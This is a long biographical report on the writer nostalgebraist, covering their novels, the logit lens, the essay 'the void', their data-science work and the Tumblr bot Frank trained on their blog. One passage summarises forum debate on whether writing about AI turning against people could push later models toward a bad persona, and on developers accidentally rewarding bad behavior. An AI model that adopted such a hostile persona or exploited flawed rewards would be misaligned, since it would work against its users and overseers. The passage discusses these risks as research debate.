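# nostalgebraist on their own background and work

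## The pseudonym, the blog and the public profile

nostalgebraist is the pseudonym of a writer who publishes online: a blog on Tumblr, several novels, and essays about language models, the kind of program that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the essays also appear on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members write a great deal about artificial intelligence and its risks.

Many AI researchers know nostalgebraist from two pieces. In August 2020 nostalgebraist posted "interpreting GPT: the logit lens", which described a way to see, at each layer of a language model, which word the model would guess next if the computation stopped there. The other piece, *the void* (June 2025), is an essay of about 17,000 words on how AI companies trained their models to play a "helpful assistant" whose character nobody had worked out in much detail.

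Because nostalgebraist has chosen to write under a pseudonym, this report treats their public statements under that name as first-hand evidence about them. It attributes other people's descriptions of them to those people by name. The identity behind the pseudonym is outside the report's scope, so it leaves out even small clues to who they are.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token, or piece, of a text. Most tokens are whole words, but a rare word such as "nostalgebraist" may take several.

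During training, the model receives the beginning of a real text and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Researchers call these raw scores logits, which is where the logit lens got its name. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gave the token that really came next a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* gets smaller. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

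*llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a moisturizer review written after six weeks of use. The reviewer says their skin used to feel tight and flaky in the mornings, "but now it actually feels", and the text stops there. The next word is probably "soft" or "smooth", and probably not "expensive". To predict it correctly, a language model has to infer something about the writer, in this case that they are a pleased customer. To write a longer passage, the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and predicts again.

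A model that has had only this training is a base model, and it only continues text. If you type a question into one, you may get an answer or more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

Fine-tuning, one of two common ways to get something more specific out of a base model, means training it further on a smaller set of texts picked for a purpose. A model fine-tuned on thousands of moisturizer reviews will tend to write moisturizer reviews, and one fine-tuned on a person's blog will tend to write like that person, which is how nostalgebraist made the Tumblr bot usually known as Frank. Companies also use more elaborate forms of further training to turn a base model into an assistant.

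In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the input, and the model's weights don't change. For example, the input might contain three reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then the moisturizer review with nothing after it. The most likely next token is now one of those two words, so the model sorts the review even though nobody trained it specifically to do that.

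### The Tumblr blog

The blog is on Tumblr under the same handle and covers more than AI. The author posted the novel *Floornight* there after it grew out of a private writing exercise, according to the novel's entry on TV Tropes, a fan-edited wiki about fiction. The posts on AI include several from 2020 about OpenAI's GPT models. One is about whether GPT-3 was ready for practical use with few-shot prompting. Another, whose title includes the answer "not well", is about how well GPT-2's training text captured discussion on the internet. In April 2022 the author commented on DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator.

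nostalgebraist's fullest remark about the blog's readership is in the note that introduces *the void* on LessWrong. They say they wrote the essay for a broader audience than their posts and comments on the forum, which affected its tone and how much they explained from scratch. It also made them more comfortable "casually reciting factual details from memory" without checking the originals. They then partly withdraw the warning, since most of their early LessWrong posts had also started on the blog.

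nostalgebraist says that a date or detail in a long Tumblr essay may come from memory, without having been looked up. Using the blog as a source therefore calls for some care with passing facts about other people's research. This is less of a concern when nostalgebraist describes their own work, since their memory is usually the best evidence available.

The blog has readers well outside Tumblr. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, discussed a post in which nostalgebraist had criticized the fiction written by R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As Alexander retells the criticism in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, R1 crammed its stories with "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that grab the reader at once. Alexander traces the term to the poet Allen Ginsberg. R1's eyeball kicks typically join something abstract to something physical,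 such as laughter that spills out of a broken jar and pools on the floor. One such phrase may be fine, but one every few sentences is too many.

Alexander calls this "the only good theory of taste". On this view, bad taste is the overuse of easy tricks that nearly everybody likes at first. The original post was about a machine's prose style, but Alexander extends the idea in the newsletter to children's songs, orange juice and architecture. Alexander credits part of the catalogue of tricks to another writer, Coagulopath.

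*the void* reached a more specialized readership. *llms roleplay characters* recommends it as further reading, alongside *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, and a paper by the AI company Anthropic. An alignment researcher who posts as evhub added *the void* to the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

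The replies there were warm, but some people disagreed with parts of the essay. The main disagreement was over whether writing about AI turning against people might help bring it about, because later models train on that writing and may learn from it what an AI is like. evhub agreed with basically everything else in the essay but thought this effect was small. If a model could take on only two characters, one good and one bad, evhub argued, more gloomy text in the original training data might tilt the odds slightly toward the bad one, but the training that follows has so much more influence that it would decide the outcome. Sam Marks, who also works on alignment, praised the essay but similarly objected that a kinder story about AI will not help very much if developers keep accidentally rewarding bad behavior.

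Others were less sure that later training overrides earlier training so easily. Jan Kulveit guessed that it might entrench an ugly character, such as "a persona living in Orwellian surveillance", instead of removing it. David Scott Krueger, a machine learning researcher, found the essay's challenge to the safety community's framing useful but its approach "weirdly uncharitable".

nostalgebraist joined in. In the longer discussion under *the void* (2025) on LessWrong, they admitted to having worried that by describing the problem they were making it a little more real. They also set out what the essay was for: it was meant to identify a problem, and they had left solutions for another time. (They then sketched a good many solutions anyway.) The gloomy ending, they added, was supposed to have some optimism underneath it, since a problem that few people have studied might turn out to be easy.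 They put further commentary on the blog, mostly to clarify what they mean when they attribute mental states to a model or to the assistant it plays. By their own estimate it is "not nearly as interesting as the original post".

### The LessWrong profile

nostalgebraist introduces themselves most directly in their LessWrong profile, which is only a few lines long. The profile shows a karma score above the text, which is the forum's total of votes on a member's posts and comments. The score was 6,097 in a copy of the profile whose newest listed post dates from March 2025.

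The text begins "I write original fiction," followed by "Also I have opinions about AI and stuff, sometimes." nostalgebraist thus puts fiction first on a forum where people mostly know them for writing about AI. It is hard to judge how seriously to take this. "And stuff" and "sometimes" are plainly a bit tongue-in-cheek, since nostalgebraist has written 17,000 words on the character of AI assistants. Still, they chose the order themselves, and nothing else in the profile contradicts it.

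The profile then has links to other sites under the word "Elsewhere", followed by a line about a second account: "Same person as nostalgebraist2point0, but now I have my account back." Evidently they lost the use of the original account for a while and posted under the other name in the meantime. They don't say why in the profile. Anything posted as nostalgebraist2point0 is therefore first-hand as well.

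The last line is "I have signed no contracts or agreements whose existence I cannot mention." Anyone new to the forum will wonder why somebody would announce that.

Some confidentiality agreements also forbid signers from revealing that the agreement exists, so a signer's silence looks the same as that of someone who never signed one. Only people who haven't signed such an agreement can clear this up, by saying so. Someone under a secret agreement could put the same statement in their profile, but it would be a lie, and most people are more reluctant to lie outright than to keep quiet.

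In May 2024, the issue became more pressing for people who write about AI. The news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that even admitting to such an agreement would break it. OpenAI soon said it would release former staff from those terms. But many LessWrong members work or have worked at AI companies and argue in public about how those companies behave. Readers there have good reason to wonder whether a contract is keeping someone's criticism mild. With the sentence in the profile, nostalgebraist answers that question about their own writing.

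The statement is narrower than it may seem. A person could truthfully write it while bound by an ordinary employment contract, or by a confidentiality agreement that they are free to mention. It also doesn't indicate where nostalgebraist has or hasn't worked, because someone with no connection to any AI company could write the same words. Because it is undated, it applies only to the time when nostalgebraist wrote it.

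The profile doesn't list a profession. It includes the line "I write original fiction" but doesn't specify whether the author is paid for it. They have mentioned their job in data science elsewhere.

A list of posts follows the text, and the twenty newest in that same copy go back to May 2020. Seven are from 2020, six are from 2022, and only one each is from 2021 and 2023, so "sometimes" is a fair description of the pace. Several titles use the vocabulary explained above. In the title of an August 2023 post, nostalgebraist reports that OpenAI's base models "are not sycophantic, at any size", meaning that they show no particular tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The most popular of the twenty, with 424 points, is "chinchilla's wild implications" from July 2022, which discusses research by the AI company DeepMind on how much text a language model needs for its size.

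All twenty are about AI or the theory around it, except for a catch-all page for short remarks. None is a story, and the fiction listed first in the profile is on other sites.

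## The novels

nostalgebraist has written four novels: *Floornight*, *The Northern Caves*, *Almost Nowhere* and *The Apocalypse of Herschel Schoen*. Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books, has a fifth title under the name, *The Engines of Cognition* (2021), but that is a collection of essays from LessWrong.

The first two novels came out on Archive of Our Own, a free, volunteer-run site that hosts mostly fan fiction, so an original novel is somewhat unusual there. A Goodreads reviewer who couldn't decide whether they loved or hated *The Northern Caves* still thought it was "insane to publish a full novel just for free" on the site.

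### *Floornight*

*Floornight*, which Goodreads dates to 2015, is science fiction about the soul. Two scientists at DARPA, the US military's research agency, discover that the soul physically exists and name it the pneuma. Splitting a pneuma releases more power than any nuclear reactor, but it also creates conscious minds out of nothing, many of which vanish moments later. The characters call these minds "Boltzmen", presumably after the Boltzmann brain, physicists' idea of a mind that forms by chance from drifting particles. An organization called EPRN takes over the research and keeps it secret.

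Thirty years later EPRN has a hidden station, the Sphere, four kilometers under the sea, where pneuma energy is abundant. The staff study the energy and fight off creatures made of pneuma that would wipe out humanity if they reached the surface. Before each fight a character named Maria recites a litany ending in "Weaponize the self", which prepares her for "eigensoul decomposition". The term looks like a joke on eigendecomposition, which in linear algebra breaks a matrix into simpler parts. The story gets stranger when a seemingly normal teenage boy arrives at the station.

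Readers who know the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, in which teenagers fight monsters from inside giant machines, may recognize the boy. According to TV Tropes, nostalgebraist has said that the book borrows heavily from *Evangelion*, the film *Pacific Rim* and the Southern Reach trilogy, Jeff VanderMeer's novels about a stretch of coast where nature has changed in strange ways.

According to TV Tropes, *Floornight* began as a writing exercise to see how many words nostalgebraist could get onto the page, and a plot and characters developed along the way. They planned little of it beforehand, and much of it came from their subconscious. They have admitted that there are moments in the book they would like to revise. All this comes from a fan's retelling without quotations, so the general outline is probably more trustworthy than the wording. The entry's description of the novel as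 a "semi-coherent regurgitation of thought" is the fan's own phrase.

LUDWIG, the station's AI, is funnier now than in 2015. It learned to think and speak by speed-reading a pile of digital texts. Because literature is full of metaphors, LUDWIG talks in metaphors, some of which go on for paragraphs, and it can't tell when it is rambling. Ten years later, nostalgebraist made a similar complaint about real language models.

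### *The Northern Caves*

nostalgebraist posted *The Northern Caves* in installments from April 1 to October 23, 2015, according to Fanlore's page on *The Northern Caves*. (Fanlore is a wiki about fan culture.) It is a short novel. Margins' page on *The Northern Caves*, on a site for keeping track of one's reading, gives a length of 51,787 words, so readers got about 1,800 words a week on average.

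The story concerns Leonard Salby, a fantasy author who wrote a series for young readers called Chesscourt. Salby has died, leaving an unpublished last book, also called *The Northern Caves*, which is 3,600 pages long and looks like gibberish. Members of a small online message board for his fans try to make sense of it. One of them keeps building more complicated theories, and another mostly picks fights. In 2004 the most active members meet in person, at a gathering they call Spelunk 04, to read the whole book together. They keep going for about 60 hours without sleep, on coffee and the stimulant Adderall. The gathering goes very badly. One Goodreads reviewer, Drew Perron, warns that the novel deals with suicide and drug abuse.

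Much of *The Northern Caves* consists of saved forum threads, with timestamps and signatures, the short mottoes that users attached to every message. Later the threads give way to notes and a draft report in which a member tries to explain what went wrong at the gathering. The last chapter jumps forward in time and has a more detached narrator. Even readers who disliked the plot tend to praise the portrayal of the forum. Stephen, a Goodreads reviewer, rated the story "probably 2 stars" but gave it extra credit for capturing the mood of early-2000s message boards.

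Salby turns out to have believed in two worlds, according to another Goodreads reviewer, Manuel Del Río Rodríguez. One is the "sublunar" world of everyday experience. The other, the Mundum, lies behind it and follows strict moral rules. Salby wrote the Chesscourt books partly to explore this idea and partly to find other people who shared it. The horror comes from the possibility that Salby was right, though nostalgebraist also leaves open the possibility that a group of exhausted, drugged fans have talked themselves into seeing meaning in nonsense.

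Some readers liked the uncertainty and others felt cheated. The ending is the most common complaint in the Goodreads reviews, although about three quarters of raters gave the book four or five stars. Eric Herboso objected more specifically to a disaster at a restaurant late in the book, which the Mundum seems to cause. Herboso had understood that the Mundum could make a tragedy necessary without causing it in the ordinary sense of one event leading to another, and didn't accept that a postmodern novel is free to break its own rules in this way. The final chapter changed how Herboso saw everything before it. Herboso found this clever, but also a little like being "rick-rolled", the internet prank in which a promising link leads to a Rick Astley song.

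The novel's real readers came to resemble its fictional ones. Archive of Our Own lets people comment under each chapter, and as the novel came out, readers guessed in the comments what would happen next and what it all meant. The comments were so much like the forum posts in the story that Ridley, on Goodreads years later, wondered whether nostalgebraist had arranged for some fake ones. There is no sign of that. People who enjoy picking apart a mysterious text are likely to enjoy a novel about people doing so, and will probably behave much like its characters.

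Some readers wrote fan fiction. Fanlore lists readers' works from 2015 to 2025, including one fan's attempt to write *A Thornbush Tale*, a Salby story that the novel only mentions.

nostalgebraist has commented on this attention. In Fanlore's summary, they wrote about the experience of "having a fandom" and about the effect that a large number of reviews can have on an author's later work. They connected it with something they had noticed earlier about Andrew Hussie, whose webcomic *Homestuck* had an enormous and very vocal following, and how Hussie responded to those fans. So nostalgebraist had been thinking about how an audience affects an author before they had much of an audience for their own fiction.

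### *Almost Nowhere* and *The Apocalypse of Herschel Schoen*

The third novel, *Almost Nowhere*, is far longer. Goodreads lists it at 845 pages, and Miles Jaffee, who reviewed it there in January 2025, puts it at about 300,000 words, nearly six times the length of *The Northern Caves*. Jaffee also says it is really a trilogy in one volume. Goodreads dates the ebook to July 4, 2023, nearly eight years after *The Northern Caves* ended, but this doesn't indicate when nostalgebraist started writing it.

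The blurb is a single sentence: "Once upon a time, Anne lived in a tiny and orderly universe." Jaffee describes the book as a mystery in which the reader doesn't even know how reality works. It has multiple timelines and stretches of quantum physics, and nostalgebraist uses invented words such as "bilaterals" and "sign-trains" well before explaining them. In the sixth chapter, for example, a character admires something that bilaterals can do, but the reader doesn't learn what it is until a much later chapter. Jaffee enjoyed this and found the characters very human, but preferred the first of the three books to the others and thought the third got too tangled up in stories about stories.

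According to Jaffee, nostalgebraist has apparently also said that they outline chapters the way a fan fiction author might, by theorizing about what could happen next, and that they feel they "channel" their novels more than write them. This is second-hand, like the TV Tropes account of *Floornight*, but the two accounts are fairly consistent, since in both nostalgebraist discovers the story while writing it. The outlines do suggest somewhat more planning than went into *Floornight*, though perhaps only a chapter or so ahead.

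*The Apocalypse of Herschel Schoen* is the most obscure of the four. Goodreads lists no publication date for it. Jaffee, who had read *The Northern Caves* and *Almost Nowhere*, mentioned that the author had "two more books", which suggests this novel was available by January 2025.

Few people have rated the later novels. On a copy of nostalgebraist's Goodreads page, *The Northern Caves* had 361 ratings and *Floornight* 89, while *Almost Nowhere* had 27 and *Herschel Schoen* 16. The two later books have higher average ratings, 4.30 and 4.56 out of five, compared with 3.99 and 3.75 for the two earlier ones. This is weak evidence that nostalgebraist's writing improved, because 16 ratings aren't many and people who get through 845 pages by an author probably liked that author to begin with.

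### Language models as fiction writers

nostalgebraist has also looked at how well language models write fiction. The *‘GPT-3 fiction’ directory*, a page of links on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, includes a Tumblr post of theirs on novel-writing that compares ChatGPT with code-davinci-002. The second of these was an OpenAI base model that programmers mainly used for completing computer code. It may seem an odd choice for a novelist, but a base model will try to continue the opening of a novel in the same style, while ChatGPT tends to bring its own manner with it. Another nostalgebraist post in the directory is about blandness.

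They wrote about this at more length in 2025, in *hydrogen jukeboxes*. That January DeepSeek had released R1, the model whose "eyeball kicks" Scott Alexander later wrote about. In March Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a short story by an unreleased model he called "good at creative writing". The prompt had asked for a literary story about AI and grief. The novelist Jeanette Winterson liked the story, but nostalgebraist did not.

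The title, a phrase from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, shows the trick at its best, with two words that don't normally go together producing a small jolt. The subtitle refers to the "crammed poetics" of these models. nostalgebraist describes the essay as a wrapper around a list of stylistic tics, each with many examples, that they had found in both R1 and the OpenAI model.

At first, R1's fiction seemed good to nostalgebraist, and surprisingly literary for a language model, but as they read more they saw the same few tricks over and over. They quote Coagulopath, who says R1 seems to draw on 20 or 30 stock images, such as shadows, echoes and whispers. Every line of dialogue moves the plot along, so the stories feel rushed, which Coagulopath finds boring. Asking for a different story doesn't help much, because the next one has the same problems.

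To see whether OpenAI's model was any better, nostalgebraist gave R1 the prompt Altman had used. They thought R1's story wasn't very good either, but was less bad than OpenAI's, mostly because it was less annoying. They then asked several other language models to compare the two stories, and most agreed. They did this partly for fun, and partly because they thought a model's opinion might carry more weight with people who follow AI news. Those people, they explain, tend to distrust a human who dislikes a machine's writing but are very impressed by language models. The comparison is fairly weak evidence about literary quality, since it rests on one story from each model and language models aren't obviously good judges of fiction.

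The similarity between the two stories interested nostalgebraist more. They seemed to share a narrow style that didn't quite resemble that of any human author nostalgebraist had read. The prompt could explain some of this, since both stories are about AI and grief, but it doesn't explain why two models would build their sentences in the same way. The list of tics also includes examples from other stories.

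nostalgebraist doubted that OpenAI had copied DeepSeek. Their guess was convergent evolution, the process by which unrelated animals such as sharks and dolphins end up with similar shapes. If two companies each train a model to produce what people judge to be literary, and do it in a fairly simple way, they may arrive at the same style separately. They point to a precedent: R1 had developed some of the same quirks as OpenAI's earlier model o1 when working through problems, such as saying "wait" and switching to a new idea.

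This seems plausible, although nostalgebraist offers it only as a guess. A person who rates one story at a time may well reward a striking image, and can't tell that the model has used a similar one in the last hundred stories. But the essay is about two models from early 2025, and companies have released many newer ones since.

nostalgebraist was also thinking about writing other than fiction. On March 9, 2025, they asked on LessWrong, "when will LLMs become human-level bloggers?"

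## Work in data science and the bot trained on the blog

Apart from blogging and writing novels, nostalgebraist has worked in data science. They described the job most fully in the August 2020 post on whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, was ready for practical use. People were excited about using it with few-shot prompting, but nostalgebraist was doubtful and brought up "my work in data science" to explain why.

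In their early projects, nostalgebraist assumed they would never have enough text from their own specialty to train a model from scratch, so they combined the outputs of several of the best general-purpose models available. This "worked out terribly". Nostalgebraist wanted something different from what each model had been trained to do, and had no way to adjust the models. In an invented example, a cosmetics company wants to find every moisturizer review that complains about the pump on the bottle. One general model can tell unhappy reviews from happy ones, and another can pick out the names of products. Even if both work perfectly, they won't identify the reviews that complain about the pump.

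Over time nostalgebraist moved toward fine-tuning. They found that a little data on the exact task helped much more than any general component. One of their proudest achievements in machine learning was a system for a narrow task very specific to their field, which they built from pretrained language-model parts and about 1,000 examples they had labeled themselves. The labeling took a few days, and they called it some of the most valuable time they had ever spent at work. They were still benefiting from it a year later, which puts the labeling in about 2019.

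nostalgebraist is the only source for all of this. They don't say what the system did, and they haven't pointed to anything an outsider could look at. Still, there isn't much reason to doubt them. They mention the job late in a technical argument, as a reason for caution, and someone inventing a career would probably pick something more impressive than several days of labeling. But they wrote this in 2020, and they may no longer do the same work. They don't mention a job in their long 2021 essay on the size of language models or in their 2025 account of the bot.

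### Fine-tuning or few-shot prompting

The argument that the job supported was partly about memory and time. A common method in 2020 was to take BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, and fine-tune a separate copy for each task. By nostalgebraist's account, fine-tuning took about 15 minutes on a rented graphics processor, or some hours on an ordinary laptop. Memory was the main problem, because the larger version of BERT takes up about 1.3 gigabytes and a program that uses several fine-tuned copies has to keep them all loaded.

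A program might do ten things with every customer message, such as identifying the topic, judging the mood and deciding who should answer. Fine-tuning would require ten copies of BERT, totaling 13 gigabytes, while few-shot prompting would require ten prompts for one shared model. A GPT-3 prompt could hold at most 2,048 tokens, very roughly 8 kilobytes of English, so all ten prompts would fit in less than 100 kilobytes, and an eleventh would add about 8 more at most.

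The drawback is that every call now runs an enormous model. Suppose a small model takes a hundredth of a second and the big one takes a full second. (These figures are made up; nostalgebraist complained that nobody knew the real ones well.) If each of ten steps needs the result of the one before, the customer waits a tenth of a second with the small model and ten seconds with the big one. That difference can decide whether a product succeeds. If the steps don't depend on one another, the program can run them at once and avoid most of the delay, but somebody still has to pay for ten runs of a huge model.

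The memory saving also depends on who runs the model. nostalgebraist pointed out a year later, in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (2021), that GPT-3 is about 500 times the size of BERT-large. A company running its own copy would therefore need hundreds of tasks before it saved any memory. Few-shot prompting was attractive because OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and let its customers share it.

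A reader on LessWrong asked why anyone would need ten fine-tuned copies of a model, since fine-tuning one model on all ten tasks together would bring the 13 gigabytes back down to 1.3. One answer in the thread was that people often did this with BERT and ran into problems, for which there were several competing fixes and no agreement on the best one. The thread also included a practical compromise: launch a product with few-shot prompting, collect data from its users, fine-tune on that data, and perhaps then shrink the result into a cheaper model.

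nostalgebraist had objections that would hold even if memory and time were free. Developers can keep improving a fine-tuned model by training it on the data their product collects, whereas a prompt has room for 2,048 tokens no matter how many customers there are. Few-shot prompting also forces developers to express whatever they want as a question about which text comes next, and some tasks may not fit that form very well. Finally, they get to use only a small part of what the model computes. GPT-3 produces a vast number of intermediate values on the way to each word, and nostalgebraist thought it wasteful to ignore them all and look only at the word, as if through a pinhole.

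Few-shot prompting had the advantage of needing few examples, only 32 in some of OpenAI's tests. nostalgebraist didn't think this mattered much in business. If a task is likely to make money, a company can pay an expert to spend a day or two labeling 1,000 examples, which was enough for BERT.

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game and early GPT-3 product, supported nostalgebraist's view because it ran on a fine-tuned version of the model. Before they learned this, the game had seemed like a counterexample, since it has to keep up a particular style of storytelling, which they would have expected to be too much for a short prompt. They also said their worries would be irrelevant if OpenAI managed to host fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 for large numbers of customers at a bearable cost.

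Since then, practice has mostly moved away from fine-tuning, as general models have become far better and prompts can be far longer. The usual advice today is close to that in *You probably don't want to fine-tune* (Couch, 2026), which makes exceptions for very high-volume work and for jobs where an answer can arrive in a second or a day. The high-volume exception resembles nostalgebraist's old complaint, since a small inefficiency in each call adds up over millions of calls.

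The lesson about labeling your own examples has held up better than the advice to avoid prompting. Carrigan (2026), in *will models fine tuned to particular domains start consistently outperforming frontier models*, describes a case very similar to nostalgebraist's. The investment firm Bridgewater first had its experts write detailed prompts for general models. This helped a good deal, but accuracy stayed below 80 percent. The firm then fine-tuned a model on tasks from its investors' daily work, with staff checking the ideal answers, and got significantly better results than the leading general models at a fourteenth of the cost. The explanation offered is that a prompt can only contain the expertise people can put into words, and much of what experts know shows up only in what they do. This is one firm's result on its own tasks, so it doesn't overturn the general advice, but it suggests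 that in 2020 nostalgebraist had noticed a problem that better models haven't entirely removed.

### How Frank worked

nostalgebraist's own example of something few-shot prompting could never do was Frank, the bot trained on their blog. By August 2020 they had fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 3.65 million tokens of their writing. A prompt of 2,048 tokens would have held about one part in 1,800 of that. nostalgebraist also didn't know whether GPT-3 had seen the blog in training, and if it hadn't, a short sample would have had almost nothing to call up. The arithmetic has changed a lot since. A million-token prompt, which some models could accept by early 2025, would hold more than a quarter of those posts.

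Frank is much easier for outsiders to check than the job is, because anyone could read the bot's posts on Tumblr. There were 80,138 of them by the time nostalgebraist wrote the 2021 essay. The name, short for "Francis Owen", and the habit of calling the bot "she" both came from some very early answers the bot gave to questions about its name and gender.

nostalgebraist gives the fullest account of how the bot worked in a 2025 comment under *the void*. According to the comment, the bot began with the second-largest version of GPT-2 and moved to the largest once OpenAI released it. The 2021 essay lists their sizes as 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The bot then used two models from EleutherAI, a group that builds language models and gives them away. nostalgebraist found the first, with 2.7 billion parameters, miserable to get running, but had the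 bot using the second, with 6.1 billion, in under a week. In its final months the bot ran on the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1, which was about 17 times the size of its first model.

Anyone can download the files from one of these steps. On May 12, 2021, nostalgebraist uploaded a model called *nostalgebraist-autoresponder-2_7b* to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The site lists its type as GPT-Neo, the same family as EleutherAI's 2.7-billion-parameter model, which fits the account in the essay. nostalgebraist gave the model no description, and one copy of the page shows seven downloads in the past month. The files are good evidence that the model existed by that date, but they are not enough to confirm everything about the bot, because much of its behavior came from other programs around the model.

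Somewhat surprisingly, nostalgebraist noticed little change when the bot was upgraded. In 2021 they wrote that the difference between one model size and the next was almost imperceptible, and that they might have imagined the difference they did notice. After three upgrades the bot felt a little smarter to them, but they couldn't name anything new it had learned to do, only that it went on for longer before it stopped making sense. This is one person's impression, though they had read tens of thousands of samples, and it covers only models that are tiny by today's standards. By 2025 they viewed the upgrades more favorably, and said the bot made far more sense by the end, especially with Llama.

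Several people can add to one another's posts in a Tumblr thread, and nostalgebraist used special characters to turn these threads into plain text that a model could continue. In July 2020 they looked for a more natural format, reasoning that GPT-2 would do best with a layout it had seen in its original training. The data included plenty of discussion threads, but the program OpenAI had used to clean up web pages tended to keep one post from a thread and discard the rest. GPT-2 had therefore seen much less conversation than one might expect of a model trained on the internet. nostalgebraist first assumed GPT-3 didn't have this problem, then looked further and corrected their post about this to say that it did, to some extent.

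The bot was originally meant to amuse nostalgebraist and their friends by imitating nostalgebraist. Then it became popular, and the aim shifted to entertaining Tumblr in general. Partly for that reason, nostalgebraist decided it needed to learn from other people's blogs too, and they collected more and more of them, until their own was "a pinch of salt in an ocean". The model was still supposed to write like nostalgebraist when given their username, but it did so less and less, and drifted toward a generic Tumblr style. In the last few rounds of training, they returned to an earlier practice of finishing with an extra pass over their own blog alone, which they thought brought the voice back.

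They followed the common view at the time that more data is always better, whatever its source. They took care only to remove near-duplicates. During training, they had tracked how well the model predicted text it hadn't trained on, and its predictions suddenly got worse once training began a second pass through the same text, so they concluded that repetition was harmful. They now say that the field hadn't yet understood how much data quality matters, and that apart from removing duplicates they "just threw it all in there".

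### Choosing what to post

For each of Frank's posts, the model wrote about ten candidates, and several classifiers, small programs that sort or score text, helped choose between them. The most important one predicted whether a post would get a lot of likes and reblogs compared with the average for posts from around the same time. Because the bot's audience was growing, forty likes might be high one year and low the next, and a classifier trained on the raw numbers would partly have been learning when each post appeared.

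Choosing from ten posts can make a bot much funnier than the model inside it. Suppose one in ten of the model's posts is funny. If the bot posts whatever comes first, it is funny 10 percent of the time. If it writes ten and can always spot a funny one, it succeeds whenever there is at least one among them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and no real classifier is that reliable.

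The classifiers also needed few resources to run, because nostalgebraist reused the language model. A separate classifier would have had to process English by itself, which would have taken up scarce memory on the graphics processor. Instead, nostalgebraist fed the intermediate values from one of the language model's layers into a very small extra network. These values held the kind of information nostalgebraist had complained about losing with few-shot prompting. Layers right in the middle worked best by far, above all for abstract qualities such as how engaging a post would be. nostalgebraist had the casual impression that the middle layers "understood abstract things better", and was pleased when later research found something similar.

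### Imitation and humor

nostalgebraist wrote the 2025 account in answer to a reader of *the void*. The reader took the essay to imply that AI assistants behave inconsistently because the character they play is so thin. If so, a base model trained on the writings of a real person, who has a full personality, should be less strange. Surely somebody had tried this, the reader wrote, and mentioned nostalgebraist's bot.

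nostalgebraist answered that Frank wasn't a very clean experiment. The early versions did train on one person's writing, but the models were so weak that they mostly picked up surface features of the style, plus names and ideas that nostalgebraist had written about a lot in the mid-2010s, usually in sentences that made no sense. The later models were strong enough for a fairer test, but by then the training text came from a crowd of people, and the engagement classifier was choosing the posts most likely to do well, whether or not they were the most like nostalgebraist. Frank never had a consistent character beyond being entertaining, and would contradict itself wildly about its own traits from one post to the next.

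So the bot can't settle the reader's question. It was inconsistent even though a real person's blog was in its training data from the start. That could be because the idea is wrong, but weak models and mixed data would explain it just as well. A better test would be to fine-tune a recent base model on one person's writing alone and post whatever it wrote first. nostalgebraist has thought about rebooting Frank with a much better base model, but with the same dataset, which includes many other blogs.

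They were much more confident about humor. They said Frank was often very funny, and they think of it whenever someone claims that language models can't be. They think people who say this are mostly judging by AI assistants, which are so unfunny that nostalgebraist suspects the models are doing it on purpose. Bad jokes would suit a "cheesy sci-fi robot", which is roughly the role they think assistant models have inferred they should play. Choosing posts for engagement didn't make the bot flatter people and, if anything, did the opposite. This makes some sense, since the classifier predicted how a whole audience would react, and strangers have little reason to reblog a compliment to someone else.

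Readers can check the evidence themselves, because nostalgebraist reblogged the best posts under a tag, though they admit these are cherry-picked. It is also not entirely clear who deserves credit for the jokes. In *when will LLMs become human-level bloggers* (2025), nostalgebraist complained that nobody reads blog posts by language models for their own sake. A footnote makes an exception for projects in which a person uses the models' weirdness for art or comedy, and nostalgebraist includes their own bot among these. Some of Frank's posts were presumably funny because a machine had written them, and would not have been funny from a human. Such posts are still funny, but writing them is a smaller achievement than writing a good joke.

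The same footnote gives the dates of the project as 2019 to 2023. nostalgebraist hasn't said exactly why they stopped, either there or in the longer account, but exhaustion was probably a reason. They had spent four years replacing the model, collecting data and, for much of that time, reading every post. In 2025 they wrote that the project was "so exhausting" by the end that they have never felt excited enough to start again, and that "it feels nice to just be done with it now".

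## How they came to write about language models and on LessWrong

nostalgebraist was interested in how people produce language long before any computer program could write well. They had once read a lot about it, starting with Steven Pinker's popular books and going on to more academic authors such as Gary Marcus, Jerry Fodor and John Anderson. In late 2019 they looked back on that reading in "human psycholinguists: a critical appraisal", an irritable and often funny essay about what GPT-2 could teach people who study language and the mind.

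### The old puzzle

Linguists already had detailed formal theories for determining whether an English sentence was well formed, and computers are very good at following formal rules. Yet the programs built to use language were dismal. Some did one small job, such as putting verbs into the past tense, and others were meant to do everything and did it badly. The makers of SYSTRAN, a translation system, spent decades entering millions of facts about words and grammar by hand. The public knew the result as Babel Fish, a website famous for its mistakes. nostalgebraist came to think that language was equally full of rules and exceptions, and that the brain handled it in a way nobody knew how to describe.

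Psychologists were arguing at the time about connectionism, the use of small neural networks as models of human learning. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections. Language models are very large neural networks. Psychologists often tested the small networks on the past tense. Children who have learned the "-ed" rule often apply it too widely and say "eated". The networks tended to produce blends such as "ated", an error children don't usually make.

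In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus compared 21 of these past-tense networks. The best ones came close to following the rule of copying any verb and adding "-ed". This rule works even on new verbs, as in a politician who "out-Gorbacheved Gorbachev". Marcus concluded that a network can follow rules without looking as if it contains any, and that researchers should ask what a network's design needs for this to happen. nostalgebraist loved the book and still agreed with it in 2019.

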